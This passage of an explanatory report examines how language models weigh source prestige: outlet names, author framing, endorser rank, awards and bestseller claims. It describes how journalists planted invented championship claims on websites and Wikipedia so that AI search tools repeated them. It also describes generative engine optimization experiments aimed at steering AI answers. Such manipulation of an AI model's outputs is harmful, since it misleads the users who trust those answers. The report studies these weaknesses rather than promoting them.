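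The researchers then tested the models on published journalism from AllSides, a website that collects articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each of 3,855 events, the models read three such articles and picked the best. The researchers sometimes hid the outlets' names, sometimes showed them, and sometimes swapped them, so that an article from a right-leaning outlet appeared under the name of a left-leaning one.

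Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than left-leaning or centrist ones, and showing the outlets' names widened the gap. The same right-leaning articles did much better when they carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The smaller models reacted less to the names. These preferences may help explain why models consistently tend to cite left-leaning news sources when they write answers with citations, as Dai, Cao and colleagues found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*.

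Reacting to an outlet's name may be reasonable. Readers can't tell from an article whether its quotations are real, so the outlet's record of accuracy is useful to them. But the instructions asked for an article that was well written, informative and unbiased, and a model can judge much of that from the text. It is hard to see why the same article should be rated much better written or less biased under another name.

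In another version, Khan and colleagues told the models to ignore preconceived notions about news sources and focus on the quality of the article. The instruction made little difference, and sometimes the models favoured left-leaning and centrist articles even more.

Instructions worked better when they told a model what to prioritize. In a separate test with sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritize price. Telling it to prioritize delivery time raised the share of times it chose the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%. It may be easier for a model to give more weight to a number on the page than less weight to a name it already associates with quality.

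The origin of these preferences is still unclear. How often an outlet's name appears in the same training documents as the phrase "journalistic standards" does not fully explain them. Khan and colleagues counted such documents in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings.

The test rules out only a crude version of the idea. Some of those documents may mention journalistic standards to accuse an outlet of having none, and a simple count can't distinguish that from praise. The test also used the ten collections in place of the models' actual training data, which their developers have not published. Later training clearly matters too. Meta and DeepSeek each trained the same Llama base model further, and the standard deviation of the win rates was 19 points for Meta's version and 4 for DeepSeek's.

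### Who wrote it and who endorses it

The named author can change a model's judgment of a text even when the model has nothing to compare it with. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and the sovereignty of Taiwan. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once with no author named and nine times with different authors, including "a person", "a person from China" and another language model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

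Average agreement was above 90% when the models saw no author. It fell in all four models when the author was "a person from China", and fell most, by 6.2 points, in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. For statements on international politics, it fell by about 24 points in DeepSeek Reasoner and 14 in Grok 2, but by under 3 in OpenAI's o3-mini. There was no visible effect for statements about the environment.

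Some individual ratings fell to 0% when the author's nationality was given. DeepSeek Reasoner rated an argument for Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author would support the government's One China principle. Grok 2 rated a case for universal public healthcare 95%, but 0% when it was attributed to an American, because the proposal did not match the American system.

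Germani and Spitale suggest that the models inferred the author's likely views and judged the statement by how well it matched them. If so, a rating of 0% meant that the statement was untypical of its author, not that the argument was weak. These results are only indirect evidence about prestige, because nationality is not a mark of standing and agreeing with an opinion is different from finding a claim accurate. But they show that a few words about the author can change what a model assesses. The word "prizewinning" could conceivably do the same, by leading a model to judge the author's career when the user wants to know about one claim.

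Telling a model that another language model had written the text made much less difference. It lowered Mistral's agreement by 0.85 points and raised o3-mini's by 0.6. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news article about the study, recommends asking a model to evaluate a text twice, once with the source named and once without.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, studied a signal closer to prestige, the rank of a person who endorses an answer. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, followed by a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". Each field had four ranks of endorser, which in medicine ran from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. Each endorser supported the correct answer in one version of a question and a wrong answer in another. The models also answered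 every question without an endorsement.

The models generally followed higher-ranked endorsers more. Without help, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 54.3% of the questions from one set of medical exams. Its score rose by 38.1 points when a physician endorsed the correct answer and fell by 35.6 when a physician endorsed a wrong one. When a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, the score fell by only 1.9 points. A physician's endorsement of a wrong answer also made the model more confident in its answers.

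Some of this deference is reasonable. A model that gets about half of the questions right should usually follow a physician who would get nine out of ten. It had no evidence that the physicians in this experiment were right no more often than the students. It would be more worrying if models gave up well-supported answers, and there are signs that this happens. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 69.5% on the same exams without help, and lost 37.9 points when a physician endorsed the wrong answer.

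Mammen and colleagues note that the models changed their answers most readily in algebra, although it is the most objective of the three fields. But without help the models scored only 18% to 36% on the algebra questions, and guessing among five options would give 20%, so they had little knowledge of their own to set against a professor's opinion. They also did not write out their working, because the researchers took each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters. A model that can solve the problems might behave differently.

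The same researchers reduced the effect of rank by altering the models' internal activity. They collected correct answers to about 30 questions in each field, written in the styles of people with different levels of expertise but without saying who had written them. They recorded the models' internal activity as the models processed the most expert and least expert versions, then calculated the average difference between the two. Researchers call such a difference a steering vector, because adding it to a model's activity or subtracting it can change how the model behaves. When a physician had endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting the vector brought the models' scores back towards their unaided level. Adding it made low-ranked endorsers more persuasive.

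The vector came from writing style, but it also changed how the models reacted to job titles. This suggests that models represent expert-sounding prose and stated expertise in overlapping ways. The evidence is imperfect because the expert versions were also more precise. One explained that the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 makes double-stranded breaks in DNA, while the beginner's version compared it to find-and-replace in a Word document. A practical remedy would also need to preserve the benefit of good advice, because a model that ignored physicians altogether would avoid the 35.6-point loss but give up the 38.1-point gain.

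### Asking models to rate sources directly

Asking a model how credible a source is is much easier than swapping labels on thousands of texts. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2025) gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. A model could also report a site as unknown.

The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another, where 1 means an identical order, but only 0.50 with ratings by human experts. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. They probably learned from much of the same text, so nine similar ratings may be closer to one opinion than to nine independent judgments.

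Larger models more often declined to rate a site, while smaller ones more often misidentified the site they were rating. Five of the nine models confused aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A model that makes this mistake may give a rating that is reasonable, but for the wrong organisation.

Loru and colleagues compared three models' judgments of 2,302 news outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also labeled a third of the reliable ones unreliable. All three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets than with centrist or left-leaning ones. NewsGuard's ratings also cover things like transparency and correction policies, so they don't directly measure how many of an outlet's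 claims are accurate.

The models did almost as well without seeing the outlet's homepage. GPT-4o mini had an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, of 0.79 with the homepage text and 0.77 with only the web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.85 and 0.78. Much of the models' apparent assessment of the page may therefore have been memory of the outlet's reputation.

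Models' credibility ratings are an unreliable guide to what they do when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 different comparisons. In 139 of the 195 cases, the answers favoured the same source as the models' choices between conflicting facts, but more strongly. In 38 cases, about one in five, they favoured the other source. For example, two models favoured facts from younger people but rated older people as more credible when asked.

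Khan and colleagues also found stronger preferences when they asked directly. The standard deviation of GPT-4.1 Mini's win rates for political outlets rose from 18 to 29 points, about the spread that would result if the higher outlet in a fixed ranking always won. A direct question gives the model only the outlets' names to consider, so a test with web pages is a better way to learn how it will choose between two pages.

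### When it is sound to favour an institution

A civil registry is a good source for a date of birth because its job is to record such dates from documents. Suppose registries get 90% of these dates right and social media users get 70% right, and that one of two dates must be correct. The chance that the registry is right and the user wrong is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. When the two disagree, the registry's date therefore has a 79% chance of being correct. A model that considered the dates equally likely beforehand should raise its confidence in the registry's date by 29 percentage points.

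A preference for institutions can therefore be too weak as well as too strong. In one set of tests by Schuster and colleagues, the small model Gemma 3 4B favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points on average. If the figures above are roughly right, the model should have trusted the government agencies more.

Several ordinary people can also outweigh an institution. If a second user independently gives the same date as the first, the chance that the registry is right falls from 79% to 62%, and a third independent user lowers it to 41%. If the second and third users copied the first, the chance stays at 79%. A model needs to find out where the users got the date, which is more useful than counting them.

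The registry does not have this advantage on every subject. A government agency may be a poor judge of whether its own programme worked, since it has an interest in the answer. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but point out that outside interests can lobby and capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view. They do not think any single ranking of sources is right in every context.

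A model defers to an institution when it favours that institution regardless of whether it is likely to know the answer. The models that chose a medical journal for medicine but not for computer vision were not deferring in this sense. Preferring one stranger's claim about a date of birth to another's because the first has more followers would be deference, since follower count doesn't indicate who is likely to know the date.

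Direct evidence can also make a source's reputation less relevant. If the social media user posts a genuine birth certificate, the registry's reputation matters much less, because the registry itself relies on such documents. Likewise, a model that has solved an algebra problem and rechecked every step has little reason to change its answer because a professor disagrees.

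## Awards: who sells them, what they certify and how AI search repeats them

A model has less basis for judging what an award certifies than for judging which questions a civil registry or a physician can answer, because anyone can start an award and give it an impressive name. A model might find one book described as a winner of the New York Book Festival and another as a winner of the National Book Award. Both descriptions can be true, but their value as evidence depends on who chose the winners, how many entries they chose from and what they were looking for.

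### How an award makes money

JM Northern Media, an American company, ran the New York Book Festival and at least 14 similar competitions. Writer Beware's *Awards Profiteering*, a 2013 post on a blog that warns authors about scams, explains how such companies make money. They start by sending mass emails inviting authors to enter. Entry cost $50, or $75 for the Hollywood Book Festival, with 10% off for entering more than one festival at a time. Every festival had at least 15 categories, which gave authors a reason to enter a book more than once. The company promised "a panel of industry experts" but did not name them.

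The entry form also asked authors whether they would buy promotional items or a critique of their book, and the company's publicity business sold critiques for $150 and $350. Most winners received only a certificate, which costs very little to produce, and winners could pay another $75 per title to appear on a marketing website. The company promised each festival's grand prize winner $500 to $1,500 and a plane ticket to the ceremony. One winner who went found no festival beyond drinks, snacks and a display of the honoured books. Three winners told Writer Beware that their money had arrived. Later winners complained that theirs had not, and one received her $1,500 only after California's attorney general took up the case.

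According to a news report, the Hollywood festival attracted 2,740 entries in 2012. At $75 each, that is $205,500. Writer Beware then guessed that the other 14 festivals drew 1,500 entries each, which it considers a low estimate. At $50 an entry, they would bring the total to over $1.25 million a year. Both totals are income before costs. The Alliance of Independent Authors, a non-profit association for self-publishing authors that rates awards, lists eight of the company's festivals, including Hollywood, at $50 an entry. At that price, Hollywood's 2,740 entries would bring in $137,000. Several competing awards charge more, such as the Nautilus Book Awards, at $175 to $195.

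Selling merchandise to award winners can be a business in itself. The most striking example in Writer Beware's *Awards Profiteers* (2015, updated several times since) is the Jenkins Group, which sells self-publishing services and runs at least six awards. It offered winners of its children's book award 35 items, from a $5 certificate folder to a $1,423 marketing package. By October 2025 it had reduced the range and dropped some of the most expensive items.

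Few organisers publish how many entrants win, but the journalist Mary Garden gives the figures for an award she entered in 2025, which she does not name. She paid $99 to enter her memoir. Of the 129 entries in 17 categories, 97 (three-quarters) became finalists and 45 (more than a third) won gold, silver or bronze. One winner was the only entrant in her category. If half the entries contained an error, an error-free book could have been at most twice as likely as a flawed one to become a finalist (a likelihood ratio of 2), even if the judges had rejected only flawed books.

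Entry fees for that award came to about $12,800 if each author entered once. Tickets to the awards dinner cost $275, so 47 diners would have brought in more than all the entry fees. Garden was later invited to apply to be an unpaid judge the following year. A local newspaper had reported that one finalist was in the running for a "prestigious national book award". A search engine can find that report as easily as the award's own website.

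Businesses also buy awards. In 2008 the writer Robin Goldstein tested what the judges of one restaurant award checked. He invented a restaurant in Milan, with a wine list that included Italian wines *Wine Spectator* magazine had scored very low, and paid the magazine's $250 fee. The restaurant won an Award of Excellence. More than nine in ten of that year's roughly 4,500 applicants won an award. The magazine replied that most of the wines on the list had scored well, and that its staff had called several times and reached an answering machine. Because the judges had assessed a wine list, the award was some evidence about the list's quality but didn't show that the restaurant existed.

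### Why a fee proves little

Running a competition costs money, and many respectable awards charge for entry. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business and published Garden's account, points out that most book awards charge authors a fee. Awards that are free for authors typically accept books only from traditional publishers or require a nomination, so a self-published author who refused to pay would have few left to enter. Friedman thinks that some paid awards are useful and others do little harm, but that most make no difference to a writer's career or sales.

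Several readers pointed out in the comments on the blog Writer Beware that the National Book Awards charge $135 a title. The blog replied that publishers usually pay that fee, and that a high fee is only one of six warning signs. The others are unsolicited invitations, dozens of categories, anonymous judges, prizes that cost the organiser little and a range of extras to buy. The blog advises authors to think very carefully about any award with more than four of the six.

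That rule would probably have missed Garden's award. The award had four of the signs: it advertised on social media, charged $99, handed out trophies and sold dinner tickets. But it had only 17 categories, and its judges came on stage at the ceremony. The rule leaves out the share of entrants who win, which is the most informative number for a reader.

The Alliance of Independent Authors considers a wider range of features. It looks for named judges and clear criteria, prizes in proportion to the fees, contracts that leave authors their rights and an absence of expensive extras. It also warns against events that hand out awards "like Halloween candy". These are some of its ratings, from "partner" at the top to "fail" at the bottom:

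| Award | Entry fee | Categories | Judges | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Rubery Book Award | £36 or $60 | Not given | Disclosed | Partner |
| Foreword INDIES | $89 | 56 | Anonymous, but process disclosed | Pass |
| Readers' Favorite | $89–$109 | 132 | Anonymous | Mixed |
| Los Angeles Book Festival | $50 | 19 | Anonymous | Fail |
| Independent Publisher Book Awards | $85 | 105 | Anonymous | Fail |
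| IACP Cookbook Awards | $175–$200 | 16 | Anonymous | Fail |

Disclosure is a better guide to an award's quality than its fee or number of categories. The Rubery award names its judges and pays £1,500 for its book of the year, while the Independent Publisher awards warn in their FAQ that judges may not read the books. The Los Angeles festival is cheap but fails, and Foreword passes despite charging nearly twice as much. The cookbook awards have the fewest categories of those listed, but winners must pay at least $500 for a licence to display the seal.

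Even so, the ratings involve a good deal of judgment. Foreword passes even though it also sells seals and advertising to its winners. Readers' Favorite gets a middling rating from the Alliance of Independent Authors but appears on Writer Beware's list of profiteers. The Alliance also has an interest in the ratings, since only awards that join it as partner members can receive its top rating. That does not make the ratings wrong, but a model that treated them as neutral would be using one prestige signal to verify another.

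A more serious limitation for judging sources is that the criteria were written to protect authors. They cover whether an award treats entrants fairly, not whether anyone checks the books' facts. The Kindle Book Review's award passes, for example, although readers choose its winners by popular vote. A model could use the ratings to discount a badge from an award that fails, but not to conclude that a book is accurate because it won a well-run award.

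### What a juried prize certifies

A respected jury of historians can also miss false evidence. Michael Bellesiles's *Arming America* won the Bancroft Prize, which Columbia University gives for books on American history, in 2001. Bellesiles argued that few Americans owned guns before the mid-nineteenth century. As part of his evidence, he reported that surprisingly few probate inventories, which list the possessions people left when they died, mentioned a gun.

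Other scholars checked the inventories and could not reproduce Bellesiles's numbers. He had also cited records from San Francisco that the earthquake and fire of 1906 had apparently destroyed. Emory University, where he taught, asked three outside historians to investigate, and they found serious failings in his work with the inventories. Bellesiles denied fabricating evidence, but he resigned. In December 2002 Columbia withdrew the prize, which it had never done before.

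A jury that has to read a long list of books can judge whether an argument is original, well organised and consistent with what the judges already know, but it cannot check every footnote against the archives. The prize was therefore better evidence that *Arming America* was an ambitious work of history than that its percentages were correct. Once other scholars had checked the inventories, readers who knew their results no longer needed the jury's opinion on the percentages.

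The lack of other withdrawals doesn't show that the other Bancroft winners are accurate. *Arming America* attracted unusual scrutiny because its subject mattered to the politics of gun control, and most prizewinning histories never face such a check. The case also doesn't show that the prize is worthless. Columbia had a reputation to protect, which gave it a reason to correct its mistake, while a company that depends on entry fees would gain little by withdrawing an award. Web pages from 2001 and 2002 may still describe Bellesiles as a Bancroft winner, so a model that finds a prize on an old page should check whether the author kept it.

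Readers' enjoyment of prizewinning books is easier to measure than the books' accuracy. In *The Paradox of Publicity*, Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey (2014) studied thousands of reviews on Goodreads of 64 books that had won or been shortlisted for prestigious prizes between 2007 and 2011. After the prizes were announced, the winning books attracted more readers, but their ratings fell more steeply than those of books that were only shortlisted. The text of the books had not changed, and the judges had thought highly of both groups, so the difference probably came from the readers.

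Kovács and Sharkey offer two explanations for prizewinners' lower star ratings. A prize attracts readers who would not otherwise have chosen the book, and more of them dislike that sort of book. Some readers also dislike a book more because it is popular. In both cases, the prize is partly responsible for the lower rating. A model that compared a prizewinner's rating directly with that of a book that had won nothing could underestimate how much readers who like that kind of writing would enjoy the prizewinner.

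### Two invented championships

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a "South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship" that does not exist. The others on the list were invented reporters and real ones who had given him permission.

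Within a day, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating Germain's claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Germain's BBC article, as quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). The chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. The line should have made no difference, because it came from the person who wrote the hoax.

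The title of Schneier's post is a little misleading. A day is far too short for a company to train a new model on an article, so the chatbots almost certainly found it by searching the web. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that there was almost no search interest in the subject. With little else for the chatbots to find, one page could easily dominate the results.

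Germain repeated the trick with an article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for the topic during their interview, Google's AI Overview described a fictitious sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to take the hot-dog title from Germain with an article of her own and failed. He suspects his BBC report helped him keep it, because it repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can strengthen it in much the same way as the duplicated tables did in Schuster and colleagues' experiments.

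The debunking also helped some models answer correctly. On the day of Schneier's post, a reader asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about hot-dog-eating journalists. Grok replied that Germain was a self-proclaimed champion who had published a deliberately fake article. Several news outlets had covered the stunt by then, so the correct answer was already available to Grok. The hula-hoop result better shows what happens when nobody has published a correction.

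The second invented title was world champion of *6 Nimmt!*, a German card game from 1994 that had no world championship. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Ron Stoner describes how he announced his victory on a website he had set up and added a paragraph about it to the game's Wikipedia article, citing his own site. Several leading chatbots then named him as the champion.

Stoner wrote both the Wikipedia paragraph and the website that agreed with it, so a model that counted them as two separate sources made the same mistake as the reader who counted two badges from one marketing campaign. The Wikipedia paragraph had been there since early 2025 and disappeared within minutes of Stoner publishing his account. He warns that models trained on older copies of Wikipedia may have permanently learned the claim. That is possible, but he tested chatbots that search the web, so his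 test can't show what a model learned in training.

Both cases show that AI search tools may accept a title on the word of the person who claims it. They do not measure how much weight a model gives to real awards. Measuring that would require a label swap, in which the title is attached to some other claim, such as a date or a recommendation. In these cases the title was itself the answer, no other source contradicted it, and the questions assumed that a champion existed. A model could be easily fooled this way and still ignore a prize when deciding which of two history books to believe.

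It is unclear how sceptical the chatbots should have been, because small tournaments do take place and often the only record of the winner is a notice on the organiser's website. A model that rejected all such notices would be wrong about many genuine champions. It would have been better to attribute the claim, for example by telling the user that Germain ranks himself first on his own website and that no other source mentions the contest, and let the user decide how much weight to give it.

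Attribution also matters when researchers score such tests. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) measures how often AI search agents endorse manipulated web content, and counts a recommendation as an endorsement even if the agent adds a generic caveat such as "test it yourself". That seems right for products, because the user still gets the planted recommendation. A warning that a ranking may be a joke is more specific and gives the user a reason to doubt that claim. Neither Germain nor Stoner scored answers systematically, so we can't tell from their results how often each chatbot would fail. Claude's success on one question is encouraging but weak evidence that it is generally harder to fool.

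### What Google did about it

Google already knew that companies were publishing lists that ranked their own products first. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of its answers to questions about the best product of some kind. Search Engine Land reported that early in 2026 the search specialist Lily Ray noticed that several software companies had lost 30% to 50% of their visibility in Google's results within weeks. The losses were concentrated in the parts of their sites that contained these lists. Google had not confirmed any change to its rankings, so it is uncertain whether the lists caused the losses.

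In April a Google spokesperson said the company was aware of the tactic and had protections against common forms of manipulation, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026). In May Google amended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Ticong's *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026) reported that Google presented the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced. If so, the rules were already in force when Google's AI Overviews repeated Germain's claim.

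*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) draws on a Cornell Tech paper to explain why such manipulation is difficult to stop at its source. At the end of October, eight months after Germain's article, Google's John Mueller still described a full solution as yet to come. In an interview summarised in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026), he advised website owners against low-effort tactics because Google's systems would eventually catch them.

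A filter that caught every invented championship would still miss vanity awards, because their recipients did receive them. Garden was a finalist, and the authors with gold medals had won them. A chatbot that called their books award-winning would be correct, and could cite the organiser's website, a press release and perhaps a local newspaper. The user would be misled only if they assumed that the award was hard to win. To prevent that, a model would have to find out how many entrants there were, which the organiser may not have published.

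### Awards as a way into AI answers

Public relations firms now promote awards to their clients as a way to appear in AI answers. Research on whether an award makes a model more likely to mention a company is not very encouraging for the firms, though the idea is plausible because an award gives the company a credential to put on its website and gives other websites something to write about.

*GEO* (short for generative engine optimization), a paper that Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues first posted in 2023, popularized the idea that website owners could edit their pages to appeal to AI search. Aggarwal's team rewrote web pages using different methods and measured how many words an AI-written answer devoted to each page. The best methods raised this measure of visibility by up to 40%. Adding quotations and statistics worked well, while a more authoritative tone helped much less.

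*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods more widely and found that most had little effect. Aggarwal's team had studied only question answering, and had changed one page at a time while competing pages stayed the same. Puerto's team used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. In half of the tests, the model answered questions from web pages, news articles or debates, and in the other half it recommended retail products, video games or books from their descriptions.

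Puerto and colleagues measured how early the answer cited a document:

gain = citation position before the edit − citation position after the edit

A book that moved from fourth place to second would have a gain of 2. The edits included a more authoritative style, added statistics and added references meant to increase credibility. For most kinds of content, they produced no significant gain. The order in which the model received the documents mattered much more, which suggests that a page benefits more from ranking well in the underlying search than from sounding impressive to the model.

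The gains also shrank as more documents adopted the same method, partly because ten books competing for five recommendations cannot all move up. If a publisher's rivals also buy awards, the publisher may have to keep paying just to avoid falling behind. Similarly, in Spence's model of education, people keep buying a certificate because employers think badly of those without one.

Neither study added awards to pages, so they don't rule out that a famous prize would help. The effect of a new reference or a more confident tone is weak evidence about the effect of a Pulitzer, which will have appeared many times in a model's training data. An award could also help indirectly if newspapers write about it and link to the author's website. The links may raise the website's ranking in ordinary search, and Puerto and colleagues' results suggest that a higher ranking would help. The benefit would then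 come from the publicity, and a local news story about something else might be just as effective.

Vanity awards are well suited to producing that sort of publicity. Their prizes often consist of press releases, announcements and listings on the organiser's own websites, which are cheap to provide and put the author's name next to the word "winner". These prizes look meagre to a human reader, but they give search engines several pages that make the same claim. Models responded strongly to repeated text in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, so the listings may influence an AI answer more than the medal does, although nobody seems to have tested this.

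*Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of how models recommend brands, separates marketers' authority claims into three kinds: real credentials, such as a certification or a published clinical trial; vague phrases with no source, such as "clinically proven"; and invented studies or endorsements. A vanity award falls between the first two, because it is a real credential but has about as little behind it as a vague phrase. The study's manipulation experiments used invented studies or endorsements for fictitious brands to find the largest effect such language can have. The results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what an honest client would gain by paying for a medal.

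### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have compared how models respond to vanity awards and juried prizes. The closest evidence is about endorsements by people. Mammen and colleagues found that models followed higher-ranked endorsers more, and that this was true even of models that did poorly on the questions without help. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain this, because a student should sway an unsure model about as much as a professor does. Models have evidently learned to rank credentials, and they may have learned to rank prizes too.

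*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested whether a famous endorser changes how a model rates business models. One sentence added to the prompt said that the investor Peter Thiel, the entrepreneur Elon Musk or an unknown man named Saeid Kazemi backed the idea. Ratings were about 13 points higher with either famous name than with Kazemi's, and the two famous names differed by less than a point. The test included only about 60 ratings.

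The paper treats the whole difference as contamination, which may be too strict. Thiel chooses companies to invest in for a living, so his backing, if genuine, would be some evidence of a good business model. But the language model had only an unverified sentence that anyone could have typed, and it already had a description of the business to judge, so thirteen points is a lot to add for his name.

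If models treat awards as they treated these endorsers, they will respond strongly to prizes they recognise and weakly to the rest. That would be fairly sensible, because most vanity awards are obscure, but it would fail when an obscure award has a familiar-sounding name. Writer Beware lists two separate companies that each run an International Book Awards. Several models in Yang and Menczer's study confused an animal charity with a medical foundation, and a model that makes that mistake could easily confuse these awards with a better-known prize.

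Researchers could measure how much an award affects a model's judgment by showing it the same text labeled with a juried prize, a vanity award or no award. It would be harder to decide whether the effect was too large, because no one has published a count of errors in the books that win each award.

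## Bestseller claims: how they are made and how far they move models

Bestseller claims are hard to check, even though they concern sales and not, like awards, a jury's opinion. Publishers rarely print the number of copies sold, and the word "bestseller" has no fixed meaning. It can refer to an edited newspaper list, a count of copies sold in shops, or a rank held for an hour in a small online category.

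The *New York Times*, which publishes the best-known American list, says it surveys tens of thousands of bookstores every week. It keeps their names secret, and authors can only guess how it weights the stores' reports. In *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026), Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees the bestseller team, says the team collects data on most of the country's book sales and analyses them because it wants the lists to "reflect organic demand". The ranking is therefore partly a judgment about which sales to count. It also depends on how other books sell that week, so a book that sells 6,000 copies in a quiet week may make the list while one that sells 8,000 in a busy week does not.

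Services such as BookScan collect figures from retailers' tills, which is closer to a plain count of sales. "Sold a million copies" is a more definite claim than "bestseller", although some publishers count copies they have printed or shipped. Amazon ranks books within thousands of categories, updates the rankings as often as every hour, and can label the top book in any category a "#1 Best Seller".

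### Buying a place on a list

Authors have tried to game the *Times* list for as long as it has existed, according to Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University. In 1966 the novelist Jacqueline Susann found out from bookseller friends which stores reported to the newspaper. She bought copies of her first novel, *Valley of the Dolls*, from those stores and sent her readers there too, and the book reached number one.

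Bulk buying came to public attention in 1995 with the business book *The Discipline of Market Leaders*. Its authors had hired a firm to buy many copies while disguising where the orders came from, and the book made the list. That year the *Times* began printing a dagger (†) beside books when it detected bulk sales.

The dagger has since become common beside political books. Michigan Public (2019) reported one next to Donald Trump Jr.'s *Triggered*, which meant that customers had bought some of the copies in bulk. Electric Literature's *Are Conservative Titles Using Shady Tricks to Get Onto the Bestseller List?* raises the suspicion that some such orders come from the authors' own organisations. A dagger does not prove that a book would have missed the list without bulk orders. Not every bulk order is a trick, either, since a conference organiser may buy a copy for everyone who attends.

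The *Times* can only mark the bulk orders it notices. In 2017 *Handbook for Mortals*, a young-adult novel by an unknown author, debuted at number one on its list with very few reviews. According to Jane Friedman's *Gaming the New York Times Bestseller List*, someone had phoned stores to ask whether they reported to the *Times* and placed bulk orders with those that did. Another young-adult author worked out the scheme, and the *Times* removed the book.

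Buying 5,000 copies of a $25 book costs $125,000 whether its facts are accurate or not. Like the entry fee for a vanity award, this expense can't separate careful authors from careless ones, though it does pick out those with rich backers. McGrath says many authors still find bulk buying worth the risk because they can then call themselves *New York Times* bestselling authors in their biographies. Those biographies won't include the dagger, so a model reading them would have to look up the original list to learn that the book had one.

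### Number one in a small category

An online rank can cost much less. In 2016 the marketer Brent Underwood uploaded a photo of his foot to Amazon as a book called *Putting My Foot Down*. He filed it under two obscure subjects, one on transpersonal psychology and the other on Freemasonry and secret societies. He wrote in the *Observer* that three sales at 99 cents each were enough to make it a number one bestseller, and that the whole effort took three dollars and five minutes.

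Amazon's label was probably accurate in the sense that no other book in the category was selling better at that moment. But a reader who sees "#1 bestseller" on a cover can't tell whether the book sold three copies or three million. The wording helps a little, because an author who had reached the top of the *Times* list would normally name the newspaper. A claim that names no list, such as the banner on the almond book, is therefore more likely to refer to a list that is easy to top.

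### What popularity says about quality

Genuine sales figures are also an imperfect record of what buyers think, because people buy what others are already buying. McGrath calls a place on a bestseller list "a self-fulfilling prophecy". In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in *Science* in which they watched the same products succeed or fail several times.

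The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in every world.

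Showing the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and made the winners harder to predict. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, as a bestseller list does, instead of scattering them across the page. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which came 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world where visitors saw counts and 40th in another. A song ranked in the top five by visitors who saw no counts had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five of a given world.

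The best songs still rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, so a bestseller label is some evidence that people will enjoy a work. It is particularly useful for ruling out the really bad ones.

Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false counts, which are roughly what a bulk buyer pays for. With 12,207 new participants, they inverted the ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real. The very best songs eventually recovered, but visitors downloaded fewer songs overall, and a song's popularity became a poorer guide to its appeal. In the same way, a book that gets onto a list through bulk purchases may later attract many honest buyers, and its total sales will then seem to prove that it deserved its place.

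These experiments have limits. The songs were free and unfamiliar, the audience was young, and the only measure of quality was whether other visitors liked the music. More importantly for judging sources, readers usually can't spot a wrong date or dosage the way listeners can hear that a song is bad, so factual errors are much less likely to reduce a book's sales.

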